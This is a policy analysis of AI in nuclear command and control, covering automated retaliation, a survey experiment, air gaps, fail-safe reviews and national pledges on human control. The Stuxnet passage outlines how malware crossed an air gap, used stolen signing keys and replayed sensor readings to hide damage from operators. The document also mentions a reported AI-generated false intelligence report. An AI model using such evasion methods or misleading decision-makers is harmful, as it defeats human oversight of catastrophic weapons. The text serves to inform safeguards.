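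There is little evidence that Perimeter made Soviet leaders more patient. Its secrecy fits Yarynich's explanation that it was meant to reassure them, since a secret system can't deter an enemy. But Korobushin said that the main aim of the missile forces' control system was to launch as soon as an American launch was detected, and that he believed his engineers had achieved this. The Soviet Union therefore kept the option of launching on warning, and a leader could still have used it in a panic.

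A country can also make retaliation more certain without sensors or automatic triggers. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister that tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argue that the United States needs an automated system because its leaders have less and less time to respond to an attack. Much of the American command system dates from a period when missiles would have come from deep inside Soviet territory. They believe that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and AI-enabled weapons may leave a president too little time to consider a decision and send the order. They argue that an enemy would have more reason to attack if it believed it could strike before the president responded, and that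 automatic retaliation would remove that reason.

They repeated the proposal about five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, citing China's nuclear expansion, Russia's threats over Ukraine and North Korea's growing arsenal. They described it as an AI-enabled command system that would "partially address" the problem. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described the proposal more bluntly as giving AI control over the launch button.

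The most common reply is that such a machine could fail with nobody able to stop it. Schwartz and Horowitz point to the flight-control software behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and to the flash crash of 2010, in which automated trading helped wipe out around a trillion dollars of stock market value within minutes. The market recovered, but nobody could undo a nuclear strike. They add that an enemy might hack the machine, and that machine learning would make its decisions harder to understand.

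The strength of this objection depends on what would trigger the launch. Lowther and McGiffin's second article refers to the minutes after "a launch detection or nuclear detonation", but these are different triggers. A machine that waited for detonations would be largely safe from false alarms, but it would not save missiles in silos from the first strike. A machine that solved the problem of shrinking time would have to act on warning data alone, with no officer to notice that a radar had detected nothing. Even with two fully independent sensors, about 9% of double alarms in the illustrative warning system were false.

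Another objection is that the United States doesn't need an automatic retaliation system. Shorter warning times threaten the president and the silos much more than they threaten submarines at sea, so the main problem is ensuring that someone with authority survives to give the order. Better protection for leaders and communications would address that directly. So would giving commanders advance authority to launch, though this carries risks.

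The ChinaTalk episode on nuclear weapons and AI includes the argument that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not. One plausible reason is that Russia depends more on land-based missiles, which the Soviet Union favoured partly because its geography made submarines hard to deploy, as Burr and Savranskaya report. If that is the reason, the states with the best case for automatic retaliation are those whose forces and leaders are easiest to destroy, and more survivable forces might persuade them that they don't need it.

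### An experiment on automated threats

Perimeter was a means of retaliating after a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether a state could also use automation to win a crisis it had started. Threats against a nuclear-armed opponent are usually unconvincing, because carrying them out would invite a devastating reply. The prospect of that reply doesn't deter a computer unless someone programs it to take the consequences into account. Handing the decision to a computer is like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

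They tested this in three surveys, two of the British public and one of Members of Parliament. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia is still led by Vladimir Putin and has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

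In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, he announces that AI will launch a weapon automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order and, in the automated version, that the system is on. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervened, and said whether they would support British participation.

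| Effect of automation | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO intervened | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for intervening | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
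| Expected chance of a nuclear accident | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first survey, 20% of people strongly opposed intervention when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. But between 42% and 47% still supported intervention. Automation did not make people significantly more afraid of Russia in general or more willing to raise military spending, so the threat had fewer political drawbacks for Russia than the researchers had expected.

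*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz's article about the experiment, says that automation raised the public's belief in Russian nuclear use by over 13 points. That figure may come from the second survey, since the article mentions over 1,000 citizens, but the paper's main text gives only the first survey's 12.3 points.

MPs were less willing to intervene against the automated threat even though they considered it no more likely to end in nuclear use, which makes their result harder to explain. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in control, or that the machine's novelty would give them a better excuse for backing down. The first explanation works only if MPs dislike uncertainty about the odds itself, because a 39% risk is equally large however confident they are in the estimate.

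The MPs' estimate of 39% is surprisingly low. In the scenario, the machine would launch automatically, and intelligence agencies had confirmed it was on. An MP who took this literally should have put the risk close to 100%. Many must have doubted the intelligence, expected Putin to keep an override, or thought the machine might not work.

The design has other limits. The automated version also threatened retaliation for more actions, because merely deploying strike aircraft could set off the machine. Some of the effect on the public may therefore come from the broader threat rather than from automation. Each MP read both versions in random order, which makes a small sample more informative but the purpose of the comparison easier to guess. The nine-point difference amounts to about ten MPs. MPs answering a survey also face none of the pressure that allies, generals and voters would put on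 a government in a real crisis.

Automation may also matter less than whether a threat is explicit. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that MPs found explicit threats significantly more credible and effective than ambiguous ones, whether or not a machine was involved.

### Why a state might bluff, and what a promise would change

A state could get much of the benefit of an automated system, without the risk of an accidental launch, by falsely claiming to have one. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that no government is likely to prove such a claim by sharing its source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. But the claim can work even if opponents doubt it. Suppose a government sees a 5% chance that a rival leader would personally carry out a threat, and believes that a machine would certainly do so. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the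 rival's claim is true, its estimate of the chance that the threat will be carried out rises from 5% to 14.5%.

Even a state with a real system would have reason to mislead others about it. The ideal machine for making threats is one that its owner can secretly turn off but the enemy believes nobody can stop. The enemy can work this out too, which may be why so many MPs in the scenario doubted the machine.

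The history of Perimeter shows how hard it is to check such claims. Korobushin brought up the automatic trigger when his interviewer asked about an American directive of 1980, which according to press accounts envisaged early attacks on Soviet leaders. He said the directive would have been futile because Russia could retaliate without those leaders. It was useful to Russia for Americans to believe this, whether or not it was true. The claim was false if Surikov was right, and outsiders still can't be sure more than thirty years later.

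Bluffing about such a system is risky because other states will be less likely to believe the next threat if they discover the lie. A rival that believes the claim may also put its own forces on alert or build a similar system. In 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who then announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. Trump did not back down, although one exchange proves little.

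Schwartz and Horowitz propose a legally binding ban on automated nuclear launch, which signatories would also write into domestic law. They accept that compliance might be impossible to verify. The ban could still make bluffing harder, because a signatory could not announce that it had an automatic system without admitting to a violation. But a signatory could still hint at having one, so a promise only not to build such a system would leave states with a useful threat. A stronger promise would also rule out claiming to have a system or threatening to use one. The states that gain most from the threat have the least reason to sign, and Schwartz and Horowitz note that Russia is the only one of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states that has made no public commitment to human control.

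The wording would also have to address Perimeter. The system satisfies a pledge of human control if officers in a bunker make the final decision, and it satisfies a pledge to keep machine learning out of nuclear command if its sensors follow fixed rules, as Schwartz and Horowitz believe. If both are true, Russia could sign both pledges and keep Perimeter unchanged, unless the text prohibited automatic launch and said whether that ban covers a system that automatically transfers launch authority to junior officers.

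## What separating nuclear systems from AI would involve

A joint statement would have to deal with automatic launch and also define, in engineering terms, what keeping AI "out" of a nuclear system means. The most familiar answer is an air gap, which is a strong defence against hackers but does little to protect against bad advice from a machine. An early-warning system also can't be completely air-gapped.

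### What an air gap is and what still crosses it

Two computers with an air gap between them share no cable or radio link. Synac's *air gap*, an online glossary entry, adds that data may cross only by hand, under human control, as when a person carries a disk across a room from one computer to the other. Even a highly skilled intruder or AI can't reach the isolated computer directly from the internet.

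Companies use the term more loosely. TechTarget's *air gapping* describes a strict version, in which the isolated equipment has its own environment and often restricted access. It also describes a "logical air gap", in which machines share a network and are separated only by encryption and access rules. An intruder may find a flaw in the software that enforces those rules. Two governments could therefore both promise an air gap around their launch networks and build very different systems.

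Software and equipment have to cross even a strict air gap. Staff bring in software updates, usually on a disk or a USB stick. Technicians plug in laptops to test equipment. Suppliers deliver chips and radios whose contents the military can't fully inspect. Any of these can introduce malicious code, and so can an employee who is careless or works for an adversary.

The best-documented case is Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz even though the plant's control computers had no internet connection. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged responsibility.

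Stuxnet could cross an air gap on a USB stick. A flaw in Windows let it run as soon as someone viewed the stick's contents. Security companies later traced the earliest known infections to a handful of Iranian firms, some of which worked on industrial control systems, so a contractor may have carried it in without knowing. Parts of the program were digitally signed with keys stolen from two hardware companies, so Windows accepted them as genuine. On each new computer, Stuxnet searched for the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers. It did no physical damage unless it found the particular arrangement of equipment it was built for.

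At Natanz, Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges enough to damage them. One version also recorded normal sensor readings and replayed them, so that the operators' screens showed the plant running normally. Outside analysts estimate that Iran lost about 1,000 centrifuges.

The replayed readings are the most worrying detail for nuclear command, because the same technique could hide an incoming attack from officers. The stolen keys matter too, since checking a digital signature is the standard way to confirm that a software update is genuine. But Natanz also shows how hard it is to attack an air-gapped system. Whoever built Stuxnet needed detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment, and had to write most of the program's instructions in advance because they could not steer it reliably once it was inside. An attacker who wanted to fake a missile raid during a crisis would have to plant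 the program long before the crisis began. AI might weaken this protection, since a small model inside the program could, in principle, adapt to unfamiliar equipment without outside help.

### Data diodes and live warning data

Engineers who need to move data continuously can use a data diode, which the glossary of NIST, the American standards agency, defines as a device that lets data travel in only one direction. A common design is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a light detector at the other. No software on either side can send anything back, because the hardware to do so isn't there.

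A diode's protection depends on which way it points. If it points out of a launch centre, the crew can report the state of their missiles while nothing can enter by the same route, but the centre needs another route inwards to receive orders. If it points into a warning centre, satellite data can flow in, and an intruder inside can't use that link to send out secrets or receive new instructions. False data and malicious code can still enter with the satellite data.

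Carrying data by hand gives more control, because someone can examine a file on a separate machine before loading it. This works for software updates and target plans, which change slowly, but not for missile warning. If an officer carried a disk from the satellite terminal to the warning centre every five minutes, the readings on it would be two and a half minutes old on average before the officer picked it up, and checking them would add to the delay. American doctrine, as Shanahan quotes it, requires warning to be "timely" as well as reliable and unambiguous. A government that planned to launch on warning could not accept such delays, but one that relied on submarines and planned to ride out an attack might accept some of them. How far a state can isolate its warning system therefore depends partly on its posture.

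For these reasons, some proposals put the gap elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), written with the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, came out of three years of meetings among experts from the P5 countries. It calls for an air gap between the launch command and the systems for early warning and decision support. Warning data could still flow freely to the people who assess it, but software that detected an attack would have no connection to the launch command, so no machine could launch missiles on warning data alone.

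Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* describes a stricter design but doesn't say who proposed it. Launch systems would be physically separate from any network running analytical AI, and intelligence data would reach command centres only through data diodes with human operators. Unlike a diode, the operators could refuse to pass on data that looked wrong. With live radar tracks, however, they would have to choose between passing the data on with little scrutiny and delaying it.

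### Why AI can influence a decision across an air gap

Both designs block intrusion, but neither stops a person from carrying AI output across the gap. For example, the rules would allow an officer to take a printed summary from a language model into the emergency conference.

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, has a definition that fits this problem better. A system's *logical perimeter* extends to everyone who receives its output "without a reliable human review by an appropriate authority", and people commonly call the place where that review happens an "air gap". By this standard, a president who reads an unchecked AI summary is inside the system's boundary even if no cable runs into the room. Reliable review is hard to ensure. The West Point cadets were trained and had nothing to do but judge an aircraft's shape, yet they still sometimes dropped a correct answer on a machine's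 advice.

An air gap also doesn't prevent errors by a model installed inside it. Engineers can train a missile classifier elsewhere, bring it into a sealed bunker on a disk and run it there. It would mistake sunlight on a cloud for a missile just as it would outside. Isolation might even make the errors last longer, because updates would arrive less often and fewer specialists could monitor the model. If someone had tampered with the training data, the disk would also carry the resulting fault into the bunker.

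In *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, a September speech in Washington, Shanahan (2026) argued that the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" and speeding up decisions, rather than from AI with direct authority over the weapons. In an article the previous year, he suggested that national security leaders should, at a minimum, require explicit disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear options. A label on a briefing page would need no engineering and little effort, and it would give a president a reason to ask for the original reports, although an agency can label only the AI use it knows about.

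### Which nuclear facilities a proposal covers

News reports and proposals sometimes refer to protecting "nuclear facilities" from AI, a term that could mean missile bases, command centres, weapons laboratories, enrichment plants like Natanz or power stations. The Future of Life Institute means NC3, and its framework contains no measures for power plants. Tianjiao Jiang's red lines also concern nuclear weapons and their command systems, and The Straits Times lists his protections for energy infrastructure separately. Pravda.Ru puts "launch systems and critical infrastructure" into one proposal, and mentions American neural networks that protect "nuclear facilities" from cyberattacks without specifying what kind of facility.

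A cyberattack on a nuclear power station could cause a blackout or a release of radioactive material, but it could not launch a missile or send a president a false warning. Power stations also belong to civilian operators with their own regulators. A statement about accidental nuclear war can leave the stations out, which would make it easier to negotiate.

Separation could also exempt much of the weapons programme. Shanahan expects AI to be highly valuable for warhead design and for the safety and security of weapons, with minimal risk in many cases. Most of that work takes place outside NC3, in laboratories where people have months to find a mistake.

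### Four degrees of separation

Governments could restrict AI within NC3 to different degrees. American commanders already apply a narrow restriction. General Cotton told reporters in August 2024 that US strategic forces prohibit the use of AI to authorise nuclear weapons operations, according to The Washington Times (2024). In the same briefing, he said AI could give decision-makers valuable tools for analysing large amounts of intelligence and surveillance data. The table starts with a slightly broader version of his rule, and each row adds to the restrictions above it.

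| Where AI is barred | What this prevents | What it costs | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorising or sending a launch order | Software that orders nuclear use by itself, or alters or invents an order on its way to the crews | Little; mainly AI that could route orders through a damaged network | STRATCOM and Jiang, for the decision itself; the Future of Life Institute, for carrying it out as well |
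| Warning and attack assessment | A shared model that makes two sensors repeat the same false alarm; undue trust in a machine's verdict | Better filtering of harmless events and faster resolution of conflicting signals | The Future of Life Institute in part: it would allow such AI only alongside another source |
| Anywhere in NC3, including maintenance and cyber defence | AI that enters through a support system and ends up influencing a decision; disputes over which uses are harmless | Early detection of failing parts and of intruders; a search through every system for hidden AI | Anyone who takes "no AI in NC3" literally |
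| Any system connected to NC3 | Errors and intrusions that spread from neighbouring networks | Most live intelligence, and eventually warning data, as AI spreads | The unnamed authors of the design in Pravda.Ru, for launch systems only |

The row on warning has the hardest tradeoff, because whether AI would make warning safer depends on how often it makes errors on two sensors at the same time, and nobody has measured that. As a compromise, the Future of Life Institute suggests that a state using AI to detect threats would also need another source of input for comparison, and could run redundant algorithms trained on different datasets. A radar feed that no model had processed would be a stronger check than a second model, since two models can learn the same mistake from different data if both datasets come from the same kind of simulation.

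A ban on any connection to AI would be hard to keep even if every government meant to honour it. A link between a nuclear system and another network that complied on the day of signing would break the ban as soon as someone installed a trained model on that network, possibly in a routine software update. The military would then have to cut the link, which might carry data that its warning officers needed, or find a way to prove that the model did not affect the data that came through.

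### What a full ban would give up

Barring AI from all of NC3 would mostly hinder routine work. Herbert Lin of Stanford University, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that machine learning is only another way to program a computer, so AI could be used anywhere in the nuclear enterprise that computers already are. His mildest example is a word processor that suggests how to finish a sentence while an officer writes a report. A literal ban would cover even this, though nobody thinks it could start a war.

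Predictive maintenance is a more serious loss. A model analyses readings from a missile or an aircraft to predict when a part will fail, so that technicians can replace it shortly beforehand. Lin cites a 2023 report that the US Air Force had adopted an AI-enabled programme of this kind. Inside NC3, the same method might predict the failure of a backup transmitter. Replacing the transmitter in time would help with the "always" half of the always/never requirement. It would also help with "never", because a government in a crisis may mistake a sudden equipment failure for the start of an attack.

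AI could also help decide who is allowed near the weapons. The Pentagon's Personnel Reliability Program continuously evaluates everyone with nuclear duties for signs of trouble such as debt, drug misuse, criminal conduct or mental illness. Lin suggests that AI could sift the large amount of information this produces and flag items for a person to review. He adds that software could recognise authorised staff by patterns such as the way they walk. These uses would strengthen human control over the weapons, although a bad model might flag innocent people or lead security officers to ignore its alerts.

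Cyber defence is the hardest use to give up. Scharre and Depp report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is still bringing AI into NC3 in this area. AI tools can detect unusual activity on a network and find weaknesses before an attacker does. A state that barred them would still face attackers who had made no such promise, including criminals and states outside the agreement. The gain from a ban would also be smaller than it sounds, because a tool that only alerts a technician cannot directly influence a launch decision. A tool that responds by itself is more dangerous, because it might disconnect a warning feed when it is most needed. A sensible rule could permit alerts but forbid automatic responses.

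For a full ban, officials would also have to search hundreds of American systems for trained models, including any that suppliers had built into commercial software without drawing attention to them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) describes these systems as spread across the Army, Navy, Air Force, combatant commands and other parts of the Pentagon.

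Lin would sort uses by their risk instead of their location. In his view, an application is safer if mistakes would do little harm, companies already do something similar, people have time to review the output, they can check it against a known truth, the system still works without the AI, and something independent can limit the damage of a failure. Predictive maintenance does well on nearly all of these criteria. A model that judges whether an attack is under way does badly on most: a mistake could be catastrophic, officers have minutes, and there is no real attack to test it against. Lin admits that the criteria have no common scale, so they can't settle a close case. But a rule that treated both uses alike would attract little support from the people who run these systems, because the two differ so much in risk.

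A total ban is wasteful, but it is easier to explain to a technician and doesn't depend on anyone correctly foreseeing how a maintenance tool might affect a president's briefing. A ban with many exceptions needs constant judgement about what is harmless, and the officials making those judgements will be under pressure to approve exceptions. The case for a total ban is strongest for the small set of systems that carry launch orders, where AI offers the least benefit.

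### Fail-safe reviews

Each state could also check its own systems for dangers, even if the five had not agreed on a definition of AI. In a fail-safe review, a government examines its nuclear forces and command system for ways that a weapon could be used by accident, by mistake or without authorization. The United States held one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, and Congress ordered another in 2021.

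The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group urged all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards, and suggested such reviews as one way to do it. Its main argument is that a state can act alone, with no negotiation, treaty or verification. The group also wanted the P5 to endorse the idea in a joint statement connected to the NPT review conference that began in April 2026.

A review could catch uses of AI that a ban would miss. Reviewers might trace every item in the president's briefing back to its source, which is the only sure way to find a summary that a language model wrote three steps earlier. Shanahan asks for similar studies, which would map how AI in conventional and intelligence systems could influence nuclear decisions, rank the effects from most likely to most dangerous, and include teams that deliberately try to make the systems fail. He expects that some findings might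 justify outright prohibitions. A state could then ban the uses that its own tests had shown to be dangerous, whereas people drafting a declaration in advance have to guess which uses those are.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* assumes that AI will enter American early-warning sensors and decision-support tools anyway. It proposes a framework for assessing the risks, including automation bias, invented outputs and exploitable software flaws. Assessment would be continuous, whereas a fail-safe review describes the systems at one moment and goes out of date when the software next changes.

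The weakness of both is that a military would be examining itself in secret. Reviewers who depend on the commands they inspect may soften their findings, and a rival government would learn only that a review had taken place, not how thorough it was. A fail-safe review can therefore make one state's forces safer without reassuring other states much.

### A ceiling on the probability of accidental launch

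In their War on the Rocks article, Saltini and Pan propose setting a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch as a target for such reviews. Their proposal follows a change in how American regulators treated nuclear power stations. Regulators at first told operators which safety features to install, without considering how likely any given accident was. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 began to estimate those probabilities, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 led regulators to use the method much more widely.

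Operators also wanted rules that specified a result and let them choose the method. In the regulator's example, a performance rule requires a parachute to open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or a device opens it automatically. "Keep a human in the loop" and "keep AI out" are both rules of the older kind, which prescribe a feature of the design without testing whether the whole system is safe. Reactor regulators found that many prescribed features no longer made sense when companies proposed new types of reactor. A ban on AI could similarly become outdated as the meaning of "AI" changes.

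Small annual probabilities add up over a long period. If the chance of an accidental launch is p each year, and the years are independent, then:

chance of at least one accident in n years = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this to several possible ceilings. The last column gives the chance that the world would have gone 65 years without an accidental launch, about as long as states have kept long-range missiles ready to fire.

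| Chance per year | Chance of an accident in 50 years | Chance of no accident in 65 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 94% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.005% | 99.99% |

A ceiling of 1% a year on the risk of an accident would still leave one quite likely within a lifetime. It also matters whether the ceiling applies to each state or to all of them together. If each of the five states had a 0.01% annual chance of an accident, the chance that at least one would have an accident within 50 years would be about 2.5%, compared with about 0.5% for a single state.

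It is much more doubtful whether anyone can estimate these probabilities, and the historical record hardly helps. Someone who initially thought the annual probability was equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% should still give the 1% figure about a one-in-three chance after 65 years without an accident. A state would need about 30,000 years without an accident to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.01% a year.

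Reactor analysts also had few accidents to study, so they broke each accident into steps. For nuclear command, the steps might be a serious alarm, the failure of officers to recognise it as false, and a leader's decision to launch. In the eighteen months to June 1980, an unusually bad period, American command posts had four serious alarms, or about 2.7 a year. Suppose officers failed to recognise one false alarm in 100, and a president launched on one in ten of those. The chance of an accidental launch would then be about 0.27% a year, or 12.5% over 50 years. If officers missed only one in 1,000, the chance would be 0.027% a year, or 1.3% over 50 years. No available data can show which of these rates is right, and the figure for the president is a pure guess.

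Reactors are a much easier case because the steps mostly concern pumps, valves and pipes, which fail often enough for analysts to count the failures. Even so, an expert panel found in 1978 that the Reactor Safety Study had greatly understated its uncertainty. Nuclear command adds an adversary, who will look for the combination of failures that analysts considered too unlikely to matter. Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole system during a real crisis, and that exercises and wargames are "crucial, yet insufficient".

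The method is more useful for comparing two designs than for certifying one. If the same president would receive the warnings under either design, the unknown chance that the president would launch cancels out, and analysts need only estimate which design would let more false warnings reach the president. This works only if AI doesn't change how the president responds. A leader who trusted a model's assessment more than an officer's might launch on a larger share of the false warnings that remained. Experiments could at least put a rough range on that effect.

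A ceiling would also draw attention to measures unrelated to AI. Lin notes that a state without vulnerable silo missiles would face less risk from a false warning. A government under a strict ceiling might find that ending launch on warning reduced its estimated risk far more than removing every trained model from its networks. It would also be judging its own compliance, since no nuclear command has a regulator like the one that can shut down an American power company's reactor.

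## What the nuclear-armed states have promised so far

Governments can't see one another's fail-safe reviews, so they have to rely on public declarations. Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a collection of official statements last reviewed in July 2026, covers seven of the nine nuclear-armed states and finds a "broad but loose consensus" on keeping a human in the loop. The seven states promise human control, but none promises to keep AI out of nuclear command. The promises differ mainly in scope. Some cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also cover carrying out the order or the information a leader uses to decide.

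### How much each promise covers

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the broadest promise in August 2022, in a joint working paper for that year's NPT review conference. They committed to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. "Informing" covers the satellites, radars and intelligence reports that shape a leader's view of an attack, and "executing" covers the coded order and the launch crews. Britain had made a narrower promise two months earlier in its defence AI strategy, where it guaranteed human political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". That wording openly leaves room for AI in those systems.

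In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, called on China and Russia to make a similar statement and said it would be very welcome "in a P5 context", according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*, which relays a Reuters report. Six months later Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first such statement that China made jointly with the United States, but it covers much less than the working paper because it leaves out both informing and executing that decision. If Beijing refused the longer wording in 2024, it would probably refuse it in a joint statement by the five.

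In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress made it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. Turning a launch key would be such an action. Unlike the diplomatic statements, the section has the authority of an act of Congress, but it sets a policy rather than a prohibition.

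China's white paper on arms control, published in November 2025, calls it essential that humans "take the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems stay under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". The Arms Control Association includes this among the nuclear pledges, although the sentence does not mention nuclear weapons. The sentence addresses the danger that a machine will act without orders, but not the danger that a machine will mislead the person who gives them.

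Three of the five states returned to the subject in their national reports to the 2026 NPT review conference. France cited the 2022 commitment. The Trump administration repeated the American pledge but changed the wording slightly, promising to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. This looks stricter than the 2022 wording, which applied only to "critical" actions and let each government decide what was critical. But it could also be looser, because one person somewhere in the process might count as a human in the loop for informing the president, whereas the 2022 wording required human involvement in every critical action. The drafters may not have intended either change.

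Russia's report went further than its earlier statements. In it, Russia declares that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation), under strict oversight by the top military and political leadership. Schwartz and Horowitz had described Russia as the only one of the five without a public commitment to human control. That description is now hard to defend, but Russia's commitment is still the vaguest of the five. It describes what Russia says it already does, and it doesn't specify which decisions or systems it covers. The declaration would also be true of Perimeter if officers in a bunker make the last decision.

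According to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), the review conference ended in May without a consensus, so these reports remain separate national statements. Russia has also objected to much of the vocabulary that a joint text would need. Commenting on a UN resolution about military AI, it called human control over AI-equipped weapons "an important constraint", but opposed using "meaningful human control" and several similar terms in international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. The objection is partly reasonable, since the nuclear-armed states lack a shared definition of these terms.

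Among the nuclear-armed states outside the NPT, India and Pakistan have endorsed human control. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Pakistan has said that it supports meaningful human control over decisions on nuclear use, and it urges all nuclear-armed states to do the same. It also endorsed the *Blueprint for Action* from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. The *Blueprint* repeats the 2022 wording on human control over informing and executing decisions on nuclear use, so Pakistan has formally accepted broader language than China has. The Arms Control Association lists no statement by Israel or North Korea.

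| Statement | Decision to use nuclear weapons | Execution of the order | Information behind the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, UK and US, August 2022 | Implied | Covered | Covered |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Covered | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| US Congress, section 1638 | Implied | Covered | Not mentioned |
| China's white paper, November 2025 | Humans bear "ultimate responsibility" | "Relevant weapons systems" under human control | Not mentioned |
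| US report, 2026 | Implied | Covered | Covered |
| Russian report, 2026 | Human judgment is "decisive" | Unclear | Unclear |
| India, February 2026 | Covered | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Pakistan | Covered | Only through the *Blueprint* | Only through the *Blueprint* |

### What the broadest promise still allows

Even the promise of August 2022 is much weaker than separation. The next table applies three rules to the same five uses of AI. The entries are interpretations, because no government has published a list of what its pledge forbids.

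| Use of AI | Human control over the decision | Human control over informing and executing | No AI in NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software orders a launch by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| AI sends the president's order to the crews, and nobody checks it | Allowed | Forbidden if this step is "critical" | Forbidden |
| A model decides that an attack is under way, and its alert goes straight to the president | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
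| The same model raises an alert, but an officer must confirm it | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A language model outside NC3 condenses intelligence reports, and an analyst reads the summary before passing it on | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Separation would add most to the 2022 promise in the fourth row. Whether the difference matters depends on how much the officer's confirmation is worth, which depends mostly on whether the officer can check each sensor directly or sees only the model's verdict. The 2022 promise allows both arrangements. A government could therefore make the promise much stronger, without banning any AI, by adding that the person who confirms an alert must have evidence that no model has processed.

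The last row is a problem for all three rules. In the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran, Washington and Beijing came close to war because of a false intelligence report that an AI had produced, according to an article in War on the Rocks (2026). If that account is right, the danger came from ordinary intelligence work, which a ban on AI in NC3 would probably not have covered. The word "informing" might cover such a report if it reached a president who was considering nuclear use, but an analyst who had read it and passed it on would already have met the requirement for human involvement.

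A strict reader could object to the second column, since Biden and Xi's sentence might implicitly protect the information a leader relies on. A leader who decides based on false information arguably isn't in control of the decision. Neither government has publicly interpreted the sentence that way, and the American practice of naming "informing" separately suggests that officials in Washington think it needs its own wording.

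### The General Assembly vote of December 2025

In October 2025 Mexico, Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta sponsored a draft United Nations resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Mexico's delegate presented it as a modest step that would cost nothing and create no new mechanism or process, according to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

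The UN General Assembly (2025) adopted the final text, under the same title, as resolution 80/23. It is broader than most of the national pledges. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to explain, as far as national security allows, how they carry out those policies. In the preamble, the Assembly expressed concern about shortened response times, automation bias and invented outputs, all of which affect the information used to make a decision.

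But the resolution does not call for separation. Its main demand is only that humans control the nuclear systems that contain AI, which implies that some will. It also doesn't name early warning, so whether it covers warning satellites and radars depends on what a government means by command, control and communications. American usage includes early warning, but the narrower Chinese usage may leave much of it out.

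The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists six nuclear-armed states among the nine opponents (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea), along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The earlier vote in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, was 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, note that some allies under the protection of nuclear-armed states also opposed the text or abstained.

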